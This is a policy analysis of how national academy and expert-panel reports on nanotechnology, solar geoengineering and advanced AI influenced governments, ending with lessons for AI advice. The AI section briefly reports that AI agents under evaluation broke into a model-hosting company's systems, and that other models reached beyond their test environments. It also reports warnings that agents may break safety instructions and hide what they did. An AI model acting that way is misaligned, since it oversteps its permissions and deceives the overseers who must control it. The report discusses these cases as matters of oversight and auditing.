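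The programme includes outdoor tests, which ARIA described as small and controlled. Before each test, the team must assess its environmental impact and consult people living nearby. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement objected that ARIA had written its own rules, leaving scientists accountable only to other scientists. It also asked who would decide what "small" meant once such tests became normal. ARIA could reply that there was no national law on solar geoengineering experiments for it to follow. But ARIA wants the results and also sets the limits, which is a weaker check than the separate permit the chief advisers proposed.

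British public opinion gave ARIA partial support. UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* reports that participants supported research, particularly computer modelling, if it followed a strong ethical framework and did not distract from cutting emissions. They were more cautious about using the technology.

### Does precaution mean non-use?

The campaign for a non-use agreement, which more than 600 academics support, calls on governments to promise never to use solar geoengineering. It also wants them to ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and stop funding the technology's development. African governments have given the campaign the most diplomatic support, and in July 2025 all 54 African countries reaffirmed that they wanted such an agreement. The UN Environment Assembly tried to discuss the subject in 2024 but failed to agree even on a Swiss proposal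 for an expert group. According to SAPEA, the United States and Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of language on governing research or on non-use.

The campaign's argument starts from the precautionary principle, which in a strict version forbids an action until there is proof that it will not cause significant harm. Small experiments can show how particles form and spread, but not how monsoons would respond to decades of global cooling. Only a global programme could show that, and by then people would already be exposed to the harm. If proof is impossible before large-scale use, a moratorium that lasts until there is proof is a permanent ban, and governments should say so. Several SAPEA members found no legal precedent to suggest that large-scale use could ever satisfy the principle, and they noted that it might also breach states' duty not to cause serious environmental harm across borders.

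In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a working paper which concluded that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response". The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign welcomed the finding but complained in *Precaution Means Non-Use* that the paper's evidence did not consistently support its other conclusions.

Supporters of research apply precaution to climate change too. They argue that if warming might cross a dangerous threshold, abandoning research removes an option that governments might need and leaves them less prepared if another country acts. This is a good argument for modelling, monitoring and limited experiments, but a weaker one for eventual use, because it includes no explanation of how research could provide the missing proof. The chief advisers also left unclear whether it could. They called the risks "inherently not fully predictable", yet asked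 for reviews every five to ten years, which make sense only if new evidence could change the conclusion.

### Scientists in the simulated negotiations

ARIA also paid for studies of how governments might negotiate over the technology. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), published in November, describes a project led by the Centre for Future Generations. More than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and members of the public, along with 22 experts, helped write four scenarios set in 2036. In one, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true.

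Danielle Young of the University of Leeds then led three two-day crisis simulations. Thirty-five academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other parties, each with its own aims and limits. They tried to agree on rules for stratospheric aerosols and failed all three times. National rivalry and sovereignty shaped the talks more than the climate did. The other players often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and let misinformation obstruct agreement. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves could not negotiate on equal terms.

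Three exercises with 35 people cannot show how likely real talks are to fail, and the organisers had built current geopolitical tensions into the rules. ARIA's programme director, Mark Symes, concluded that the world needs more independent research and monitoring, which ARIA funds. But he also acknowledged that evidence alone would not resolve political disagreements.

The Royal Society's more hopeful results assumed the kind of broad agreement that the players in the simulations could not reach. The simulations also point to a weakness in the chief advisers' treaty, which would forbid use but permit some outdoor research. Governments in the simulations used the lack of an agreed boundary between research and use to protect their own experiments.

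## Academy and expert-panel advice on AI up to 2026

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering gave the British government 21 recommendations on nanotechnology. In November 2023 the government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable systems. The two academies responded with joint advice, written with the British Academy and the Academy of Medical Sciences, that was fewer than 500 words long.

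In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the UK's four national academies asked for ways to deal with both AI's present effects on people and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk", meaning the danger that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. They gave more space to present effects and argued that near-term harms could "erode trust and hinder adoption" of useful technology, which is roughly what happened with genetically modified crops. They also wanted the public involved from the start, as the 2004 nanotechnology group had wanted.

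The 2004 group had told particular departments and regulators what to do, but the four academies did not say who should act on their advice. They supported "comprehensive AI safety standards" without specifying what the standards should require or who should write them. No minister could accept or refuse such advice, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence of its influence. Their most definite promise was to supply experts to look out for new risks. The Royal Society has since done something similar as an outside reviewer of an international report on AI safety.

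### What the US academies have studied

The US academies have published far more. In September 2026, when the risks of the newest models were in the news, Kearney (2026) highlighted two consensus studies and one rapid expert consultation in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* web page lists about 30 other announcements, articles and reports. The table combines the two lists.

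| Question | What the US academies listed |
|---|---|
| Jobs and skills | Consensus study, 2025 |
| Biology and biosecurity | Consensus study, 2025 |
| Cyberattacks and defence | Rapid expert consultation, June 2026 |
| Health and medicine | Two special publications, 2025 |
| AI models for the Department of Energy's research | Recommendations, December 2025 |
| Use of AI by scientists | Editorial by an expert group, 2024 |
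| Security of AI systems themselves | Workshop, April 2026 |
| Loss of human control over AI | No report |
| Testing and auditing of frontier models | No report |
| Whether to slow or pause development | No report |

Both lists are selections, and workshop speakers may well have discussed the subjects in the last three rows. But Kearney was responding to worries about the newest models and would have had good reason to mention a report on controlling or testing them. Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said in the same article that the academies had "played a leading role" in guiding decision-makers whenever a breakthrough technology emerged. He could cite a document on each of jobs, biology and cybersecurity.

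The study of work seems to have taken longest. It came out in 2025 and, if the academies' project codes follow the calendar, began in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists published important evidence on jobs in 2025, probably too late for the committee to use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares two of these findings. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel thought different institutions could explain the contrast, though the American figure covers only young workers. It concluded that research did not yet show clearly how AI would affect the labour market.

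The life sciences study was quicker. Its project code dates from 2024, and it was released in March 2025. Its general message was that AI tools could strengthen American defences against biological threats but would need monitoring and safeguards against misuse. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The companies were responding to their own tests, so this is poor evidence that the academies influenced them. In July 2026 the UN panel still said that scientists could not judge the size of this risk with confidence.

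### Buying time in cybersecurity

Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna wrote the rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity, which had private rather than government funding. They expected AI to favour attackers at first, because it reduces the time, skill and effort that an attack needs, according to the academies' own news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). Later it could favour defenders. Most organisations now check their systems from time to time and repair what they find, but with AI they could search for flaws, fix them and watch for intruders continuously. England said the task for policymakers was to shorten the interval between the two periods.

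If a company gives its most capable model only to trusted defenders, they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a tool as good. The paper said such restrictions "may help buy time", but that the same capabilities would probably spread around the world, and it put more weight on building systems that can withstand attack. It also warned that AI's abilities in this area were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, which makes it hard to judge how much time a restriction gives defenders.

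Companies had started restricting access before the academies published. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The consultation therefore supported an existing practice. Bliss said the spread of the internet around 2000 had shown that security gets less attention than new capabilities unless people have an incentive to provide it. A company that holds back its best model gives up sales, so a voluntary restriction lasts only as long as the company accepts that loss.

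The UN panel worried instead that each developer decides for itself how dangerous a model must be before it limits access, and that nobody outside verifies the decision. Verifying it would require auditing, a subject on which the US academies listed no report.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

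More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, most of them from universities and research institutes, and more than 100 experts contributed in all. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries has 29 names, including China but not the United States. The panel gave technical comments, but the writers had full discretion over the text. Governments have less power over this report than over the IPCC's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

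OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses, were among the other parties that saw drafts. The secretariat consists of staff from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The companies hold much of the evidence, so an academy committee on frontier AI would also have to ask them for it, though a sceptic could object that they or the British government are too close to the report.

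Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable general-purpose systems. They sorted these into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition did not treat them as separate subjects, partly because the UN was setting up a panel that could deal with them.

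Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues put more stress on how slowly evidence of harm accumulates while the systems improve than on the growing difficulty of control. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

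The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it describes how developers manage risk. Their methods include "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law.

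A government can still draw advice from a report that offers none. Officials at the Australian Department of Industry wrote in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, that the uncertainty about AI's future showed a need for developers and policymakers to adopt risk management practices. Australia had nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel. The page is some evidence that officials read the report, but not that they changed a policy because of it.

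The clearest sign of influence is that the UN panel also wrote of an "evidence dilemma", citing Bengio and colleagues. But Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to his report, are members, so the phrase may not have spread beyond people who already used it. The same difficulty arose in 2009, when several of the people who assessed Britain's nanotechnology report had helped write it.

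### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel resulted directly from a recommendation by a high-level body that advised the UN Secretary-General, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of intergovernmental meetings. The advice succeeded by the simplest test of influence, since governments acted on it, although creating a committee requires much less of them than regulating a company.

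China Daily's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Three UN bodies reviewed them, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the 40 as a single list in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, cast by the United States and Paraguay. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained, objecting that the Russian member had close links with state institutions. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreement.

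The panel's members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity for three years, and its findings do not need the UN's approval. Two members are American, although their government voted against the panel, and two are Chinese. Academies mostly draw their committees from one country, but the UN chose members for expertise and for balance between regions and between men and women. That gives the panel a better claim to legitimacy in countries that build no frontier AI, but the American vote shows that this claim mattered little to the government of the country whose companies build most of it.

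The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report within three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) released it on 1 July. The speed meant a weaker consensus, since members affirmed only "broad" agreement and none had to endorse every point.

The panel took a wider view than Bengio and colleagues, considering who benefits from AI and who makes decisions about it as well as the dangers to control and security. It reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and that 118 countries took no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also covered languages that AI handles badly, children's safety and human rights. On control, it found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would obey their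 instructions. It wrote that because developers largely design their own safety tests, the public's assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The General Assembly told the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. According to Mila, Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, saw this as protection against having their work politicised. The rule is hard to follow. In its human rights chapter, the panel said the "most urgent" shift required in governance was from moderating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems. It also called a UN-based forum for governments and AI developers "one promising option". Both are effectively recommendations, and a UN panel that favours a UN forum will not persuade the Americans who objected to it.

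The resolution's ban on military subjects is firmer. The panel could not consider autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological risks. It also admitted that it had little evidence on whether existing rules and codes work. It had counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, but few of them included any measurement of their own results, so a government could not have learned from the panel which rule to adopt.

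In September the panel showed it could respond to an event. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's brief on the case on 21 September, as world leaders were gathering in New York. The panel blamed neglect of basic security practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they had done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. It pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents.

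A few days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. The allegation comes from one outlet, Byline Times. The panel's preliminary report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Members have also promised not to take instructions from anyone. Disclosure did not prevent the accusation, just as it did not protect the American committee that re-examined the endangerment finding on greenhouse gases.

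The panel's visible effect on governments is small so far. It presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities there. Guterres had recommended the panel's members and supports its work, so his speech is weak evidence of how national governments received it. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York in May.

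### The American accord of September 2026

The United States acted without waiting for any of these bodies. On 29 September, eight days after the panel's brief, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everything. Companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

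The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an external auditor and an audit committee. It also overlaps with the UN panel's brief, which had mentioned independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Given the timing, the brief may have influenced the arrangement, but company disclosures are a better explanation, because the American government had opposed the panel's existence and auditing was a familiar idea in business and AI policy. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also cites a mid-September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

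In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies and then built an executive order on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under both presidents the companies made the promises, and officials did not need a committee to tell them what the companies would accept.

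The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists as follows in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| By the end of | Step for each company |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
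| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. This only partly answers the UN panel's complaint about developer goodwill, because an outsider will examine the controls but the company still decides what they must achieve. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. EU law will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems there to report serious incidents, which the accord's four layers do not cover.

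In October the White House also wanted advice on AI's risks and opportunities. Congress had sent a similar request about nanotechnology to the academies in 2003, but the White House turned to its own officials. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), about a third of the time that a quick consensus study takes. By mid-October, before issuing its report, it had told the companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026) and had warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

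## Which features of the reports went with influence

The White House turned to its own officials for advice on AI, but governments had academy reports to draw on for nanotechnology and geoengineering. They used those reports differently enough that a comparison is useful.

The table rates the main reports on the four tests of influence. "Clear" means the report explains a change better than any other cause. "Partial" means officials did some of what the report recommended, or another cause explains the change about as well. "Little" means officials did far less than the report recommended, or had started before it was published. These ratings are judgements, and another reader might move several of them by a step.

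| Report | Recommendations carried out | Adopted in law | New money | Terms in later debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British academies on nanotechnology, 2004 | Partial: dialogue and a review, but no research centre | Partial: EU rules, 5½ to 15½ years later | Little | Clear |
| US academies on nanotechnology, 2006–2013 | Partial: a better federal strategy, but no separate body to direct it | None | Little | Little |
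| Royal Society on geoengineering, 2009 | Little | None | Little | Clear |
| US academies on geoengineering, 2015 | Partial: more measurement of the stratosphere | Little: carbon removal subsidies had stronger causes | Partial | Partial |
| US academies on solar geoengineering, 2021 | Little: a White House research plan, but no programme | None | None | Partial |
| EU chief scientific advisers on solar geoengineering, 2024 | Partial: Parliament and ministers called for a moratorium | None | Too early | Too early |

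The American nanotechnology reports share a row because they gave much of the same advice to mostly the same agencies. The table leaves out the Royal Society's 2025 briefing because it recommended no policy, and the French Academy's 2025 report because it is barely a year old.

The only clear ratings are for vocabulary, which a government can easily adopt. Eight features of the reports might explain the rest of the pattern. With only six rows, some will match it by chance, so the most useful way to check each explanation is to look at the report that fits it worst.

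### Who asked, and for how much

Commissioning a report seems to secure a reply, but action depends more on whether the sponsor has a decision to make, as the European Commission did when it needed a position for international talks. Five of the six rows in the table are for reports with official sponsors, and both the British government and the American nanotechnology agencies wrote formal replies. Three federal agencies helped to pay for the 2021 American report, but no administration carried out its plan. No department had asked for the Royal Society's 2009 report, yet its two classes of geoengineering became standard.

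American dietary advice, a case from outside these fields, suggests that a commission from Congress and recommendations addressed to one department do not guarantee full compliance. After a dispute over whether the official guidelines should mention red meat and sustainability, Congress paid the National Academies to review how two departments write them. The review led to 11 recommendations in 2017. According to Teicholz, in *USDA Fails to Fully Implement National Academies’ Advice*, a later academy report found that the Department of Agriculture had not fully carried them out. Teicholz was writing for a campaign group that wanted the guidelines changed.

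Specific advice ought to be easier to act on than general advice. The best evidence comes from *Impact Assessments of NSF Awards to the National Academies* (2023), for which the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, asked its staff which academy projects had mattered most and least, and why. Staff most often attributed success to novel or insightful recommendations, and they thought broad ones could fail even when the timing was right. They often complained that the failed projects had an unclear task. Larger budgets and more time did not bring more influence. The 20 consensus studies that staff rated highly cost $476,000 and took 22 months on average, while the eight they rated poorly cost $543,000 and took 30 months.

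These opinions, formed after the event, could differ sharply. One programme director thought a study of cybersecurity research was a great success because many people had downloaded it and it had inspired further studies, but another strongly disagreed.

Specific requests for money had little success. The British reports of 2004 and 2009 and the American report of 2021 each named a sum and a body to fund or run the research, but governments set up none of the programmes as proposed. The 2021 plan was the most detailed of the three and had the least success. By contrast, the 2015 committee set no overall budget, and Congress later paid for some of the measurements the committee had wanted.

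The difference may lie in who received the advice. The National Science Foundation was mostly judging advice about research it could fund from its own budget. A British centre for nanoparticle toxicology needed somebody to move money between departments. The Council for Science and Technology found in 2007 that nobody had the power to do so, and asked for a body that could allocate funds and a minister to champion the subject. The academies had named a sum, though, which let the Council show how far spending had fallen short.

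### Open laws, narrow hazards and review dates

Timing also mattered in the National Science Foundation's evidence, where staff mentioned good timing in explaining 12 of the successes and late or badly timed work in explaining four of the failures. The best time to give advice about rules is probably when legislators are already rewriting a law. For example, MEPs used a revision of EU cosmetics law that was already under way to tighten the rules on nanomaterials. They negotiated the text with national ministers and passed it by 633 votes to 29, according to the European Parliament's *Cosmetic products. Recast. "Cosmetics Regulation"* (2009).

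REACH, the EU's chemicals law, does not fit this pattern, because the British academies reported in time and legislators still left nanomaterials out. An open law gives advisers an opportunity, but someone inside the legislature still has to act on their advice. In the United States, the 2021 committee had no such law, which may be one reason its recommended permits for outdoor experiments were not adopted.

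A danger narrow enough to test seems to have more effect on what scientists do next than on what legislators do. Toxicologists could test the British academies' comparison of nanotubes with asbestos in the laboratory. But no law followed the work of the American committees that studied the narrow hazard of nanoparticles. A testable hazard can give officials a reason to wait for the results. Whether anyone should cool the planet is a much broader question that no experiment can answer, yet the European Parliament repeated three of the EU chief advisers' proposals on it within a year.

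The 2004 report is the best example of a built-in review, and also the best evidence that a review is not enough. Hansard (2005), the record of Parliament, shows that ministers promised the Council for Science and Technology would check progress in 2007 and 2010. In 2005 Robert May, the president of the Royal Society, welcomed Britain's lead on nanotechnology but warned that the country "must not squander this" by underfunding research, BioEd Online reported. The 2007 review backed the academies on research funding, but ministers still did not set up the research centre. The repeated American nanotechnology reviews had a similar result. The reviews in both countries kept the advice under discussion and put the shortfall on record, but officials could read them without acting on them.

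### Membership and credibility

The 2004 working group had a broader membership than the 2009 geoengineering group, which was mostly natural scientists. Both groups' terms spread widely, so a broad membership was not necessary for this kind of influence. It may matter more for legitimacy. Scholars criticised the 2021 American committee, which was almost entirely North American, for planning a programme before an international process had begun. Nobody knows whether more foreign members would have persuaded Congress, which had its own reasons to avoid the subject.

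Stephen Hilgartner, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, examines the credibility of expert advice by treating it as a kind of theatre in *Science on Stage* (Hilgartner, 2000). A committee performs in public and argues backstage. The academy keeps the deliberations confidential and the committee speaks with a single voice, so outsiders cannot easily use its internal disagreements to give a different account. The academy also publishes descriptions of what happens backstage, in which impartial people follow impersonal rules. Critics try to undermine the committee's credibility by stressing uncertainty, presenting experts who disagree or alleging bias, and insiders sometimes leak material that helps them.

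*Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (Hilgartner, 2000) compares three reports on diet and health from the US National Academy of Sciences. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy cancelled the third before publication. Because the institution and the broad subject were the same each time, the academy's good name cannot be the whole explanation for the different results. However, three cases are few, and the audience for diet reports includes a powerful food industry.

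Hilgartner's account is better at explaining why some reports survive an attack than at explaining the differences in influence in the table. Critics did not discredit the science in any of the six rows, yet governments ignored much of the advice. Credibility was perhaps necessary for influence, but all the reports had enough of it, so it cannot explain those differences.

The European advice also suggests that academies can publish their disagreements and still have influence. SAPEA, the academies' consortium, published its members' disputes over solar geoengineering, and EU institutions adopted much of the policy that the chief advisers then proposed. Those advisers gave a single answer, so perhaps only the group that gives the final advice has to be unanimous. Hilgartner also warns that open meetings may not end secrecy, because committee members may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

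### Moratoria, industry and opponents

The academies kept their audience after declining to back a moratorium. Governments were more cautious about geoengineering experiments than the Royal Society had been, but officials and campaigners on both sides used the Society's categories. The EU's chief advisers endorsed a moratorium on use, and ministers called for one in 2026, but the Commission was already hostile to the technology when it consulted the advisers.

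The kind of technology probably explains these positions better than the academies' general attitude to caution. In its 2007 review, the Council for Science and Technology accepted that worries about nanoparticles justified precaution. Greenpeace and the Soil Association, which certifies organic food, told the Council that any precautionary approach to nanotechnology had to include a moratorium. The Council rejected one because it saw no serious reason to expect global or irreversible harm. Large-scale solar geoengineering is global by design, so advisers using the same test could reject a moratorium on nanotechnology and support one on geoengineering.

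Industry had something to lose from rules on nanotechnology, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic were slow to report what they made. That would explain the weak rules in Britain and the United States, but not the cosmetics law, which MEPs passed by a huge majority although it affected an established European industry. *Explaining Transatlantic Policy Divergence* (Justo-Hanani and Dayan) attributes the growing gap between American and EU rules on nanotechnology to domestic politics and styles of policymaking. Jaspers (2012) asked why nanotechnology had not met the same hostility in Europe as genetically modified crops. Explanations like these don't depend on the academy reports. They are serious alternatives to explanations based on the reports' features, because advisers in both places were describing much the same science.

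Organised opposition did more to stop work than to start it. Campaigners and local groups helped to end outdoor tests in Britain and Sweden that an academy's size limits would have allowed. Carbon removal, which had few opponents as determined and could benefit many companies, received billions of dollars.

Governments mostly did what demanded little of them. British ministers spent about £260,000 on public dialogue about nanotechnology but refused a centre that would have cost more than £5 million a year. American agencies rewrote their strategy but kept control of their budgets. European ministers called for a halt to something that nobody in Europe was about to do. Carbon removal was an expensive exception, but industry wanted the money. The demands on government, weighed against who gains, fit these cases better than any of the eight features does. This explanation comes from the same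 six cases, so it should fit them, and only other cases could test it.

### Influence without a law

Counting laws and budgets may miss a report's most important effect. Gupta and Möller (2019), in *De facto governance*, argue that an authoritative assessment can govern a field even if no government acts on it. They borrowed the idea of de facto governance from research on nanotechnology, and define it as steering that nobody openly intends or acknowledges and that observers can recognise only from its results.

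The process starts when a prestigious body sets the boundaries of a disputed subject or divides it into categories. Researchers and officials then begin to treat the categories as normal, and funders and institutions build programmes, networks and budgets around them. By then, people are discussing how to govern the subject and have largely stopped asking whether it should exist.

The main example is the Royal Society's split between carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering. The Society sorted methods by how they change the Earth's energy balance, but it could have sorted them by where they are used. Spraying the stratosphere and fertilising the ocean both happen largely beyond national borders and raise problems of international law, while planting forests happens inside a country and may take land from the people who live on it. The Society could also have separated contained machinery,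 such as facilities that capture carbon dioxide from air, from anything that alters an open ecosystem.

After 2009, parliamentary inquiries in Britain, the United States and Germany cited the Society's report. Almost all the coordinated research projects that Gupta and Möller listed used its two classes, carbon removal and solar geoengineering, and six dealt only with solar geoengineering. A Chinese project defined the field in the Society's way but organised its research by land, atmosphere and ocean, which suggests that the standard division was not the most practical for the work. Gupta and Möller think the split also made carbon removal look uncontroversial, so researchers were slow to examine its effects on land and justice.

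*The Emergent Politics of Geoengineering* (Möller 2019), the thesis that contains the paper, adds interviews. A researcher who worked on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide said that colleagues had struggled since the Society's report to show that their method was not geoengineering. Their effort suggests that being classed as geoengineering had consequences.

The paper's second example has held up less well. The 2015 American committee had distinguished small outdoor experiments, which it thought scientists could sometimes conduct under existing norms, from large ones. Gupta and Möller suggested in 2019 that a successful Harvard balloon flight might lead to many similar tests. The flight never took place, and the committee's approval of small experiments did not make outdoor tests normal. The paper had better evidence on national security. The committee had stressed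 that one country might act alone, and at a 2017 hearing several members of Congress asked what other countries were doing.

Gupta and Möller offer their account as an illustration, not as proof of cause and effect, and they acknowledge that specialists had used similar categories since the early 1990s. One was David Keith, who co-wrote a 1992 paper with that division and later joined the Society's working group. Möller's thesis gives much of the credit for spreading the idea of geoengineering to a few well-connected people like Keith. Officials in several countries also remembered Janos Pasztor, a former UN official, as the person who introduced them to it. The Society may have helped an existing vocabulary spread faster.

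Another limit is that they left out a large European assessment from 2015, partly because its tone was neutral and it made no explicit recommendations on what the EU should develop. Including it could have shown whether a less prestigious or less directive report has the same effect. There is also a risk of calling too much "governance", because if any widely used definition counts, so does every successful textbook.

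Academy reports have influenced public discussion in other fields. Howell, Wirz and colleagues (2018), in *National academies of sciences, engineering, and medicine report on genetically engineered crops*, concluded that the US academies' 2016 report had influenced public discourse about the crops. Hicks, Zullo and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread use of National Academies consensus reports by the American public*, found that the reports had readers well beyond government. Neither result measures influence on policy, since citizens can read a report that the responsible agency has ignored.

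Academies can influence research agendas more easily than law, but less easily than vocabulary. A laboratory can take up an academy's question without a minister's permission, as the Edinburgh toxicologists did with nanotubes, but it needs grants to continue. Binding rules need a legislature or a regulator, which also hears from many others. The British academies' distinction between free and fixed nanoparticles spread quickly, but the EU took far longer to turn their advice into enforceable duties.

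### What a handful of linked cases cannot show

To know what the reports changed, an investigator would need a control group of similar technologies, in similar countries, that no academy had studied, and there is none. France comes closest for nanotechnology, but its own agencies had studied the subject. This report also covers only cases that became well known. Academies have presumably written other early reports that were forgotten, and those might share every feature in the list.

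The six rows are also not independent. Five cover reports by the British or American academies. The American geoengineering reports built on the Royal Society's, and a few people, such as Nick Pidgeon, worked on both technologies. A habit of one person or institution can therefore look like a general rule.

No nanotechnology disaster has tested the advice either. In March 2006 a German aerosol spray called Magic-Nano put about 100 people in hospital with severe breathing problems, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. The Council for Science and Technology reported that the incident had little effect on Germany's investment in nanotechnology. If the spray had contained nanoparticles, ministers might have turned to the academies' list of precautions within days, or campaigners might have asked why the academies had opposed a moratorium.

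## What the cases imply for academy advice on advanced AI

No disaster tested the academies' advice on nanotechnology, so a comparison with AI could mislead in either direction. Several scholars have compared AI with older technologies. They wrote mostly about governance in general and said little about academies, but their work shows how much we can conclude from such comparisons.

### What others learned from older technologies

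Andrew Maynard thought people had recognised the importance of the 2004 British report but had not used it as a guide. In 2023, he and Sean Dudley wrote a commentary for *Nature Nanotechnology* and summarised it in The Conversation. They argued that nanotechnology did well partly because officials and developers involved many people who were not experts in it, including activists and educators. A 2003 American act made involving such people a legal commitment. They complained that on AI, the White House mostly consulted company heads and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

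The accord that the president signed with the heads of six companies in September 2026 supports their complaint. Their account of nanotechnology is less certain, because public indifference and the lack of confirmed victims could also explain why there was no backlash.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, read 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and set them against research on earlier technologies. They drew six lessons:

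- Governments should share decisions with civil society and companies in a balanced and open way.
- The state should reduce risks and mediate between interests, as well as correct markets.
- Policy should aim at social problems as well as economic growth.
- Countries should collaborate on research and not treat AI as a race.
- AI ethics should draw on the ethics of computing more than on medical ethics.
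- Developers should practise "responsible innovation", which means anticipating effects, including the public, reflecting on their own assumptions and changing course in response.

A minister could agree with all six and do nothing, because none is addressed to anyone or has a deadline. Ulnicane and colleagues accepted that concrete recommendations would have to fit particular places and uses. In their reading of the documents, officials were enthusiastic about ethics codes and worried that regulation would stifle innovation, but hardly ever worried that codes would. Some scholars suspect that companies promote codes to delay laws. An academy that recommends a voluntary code for AI should therefore say what would show that the code had failed.

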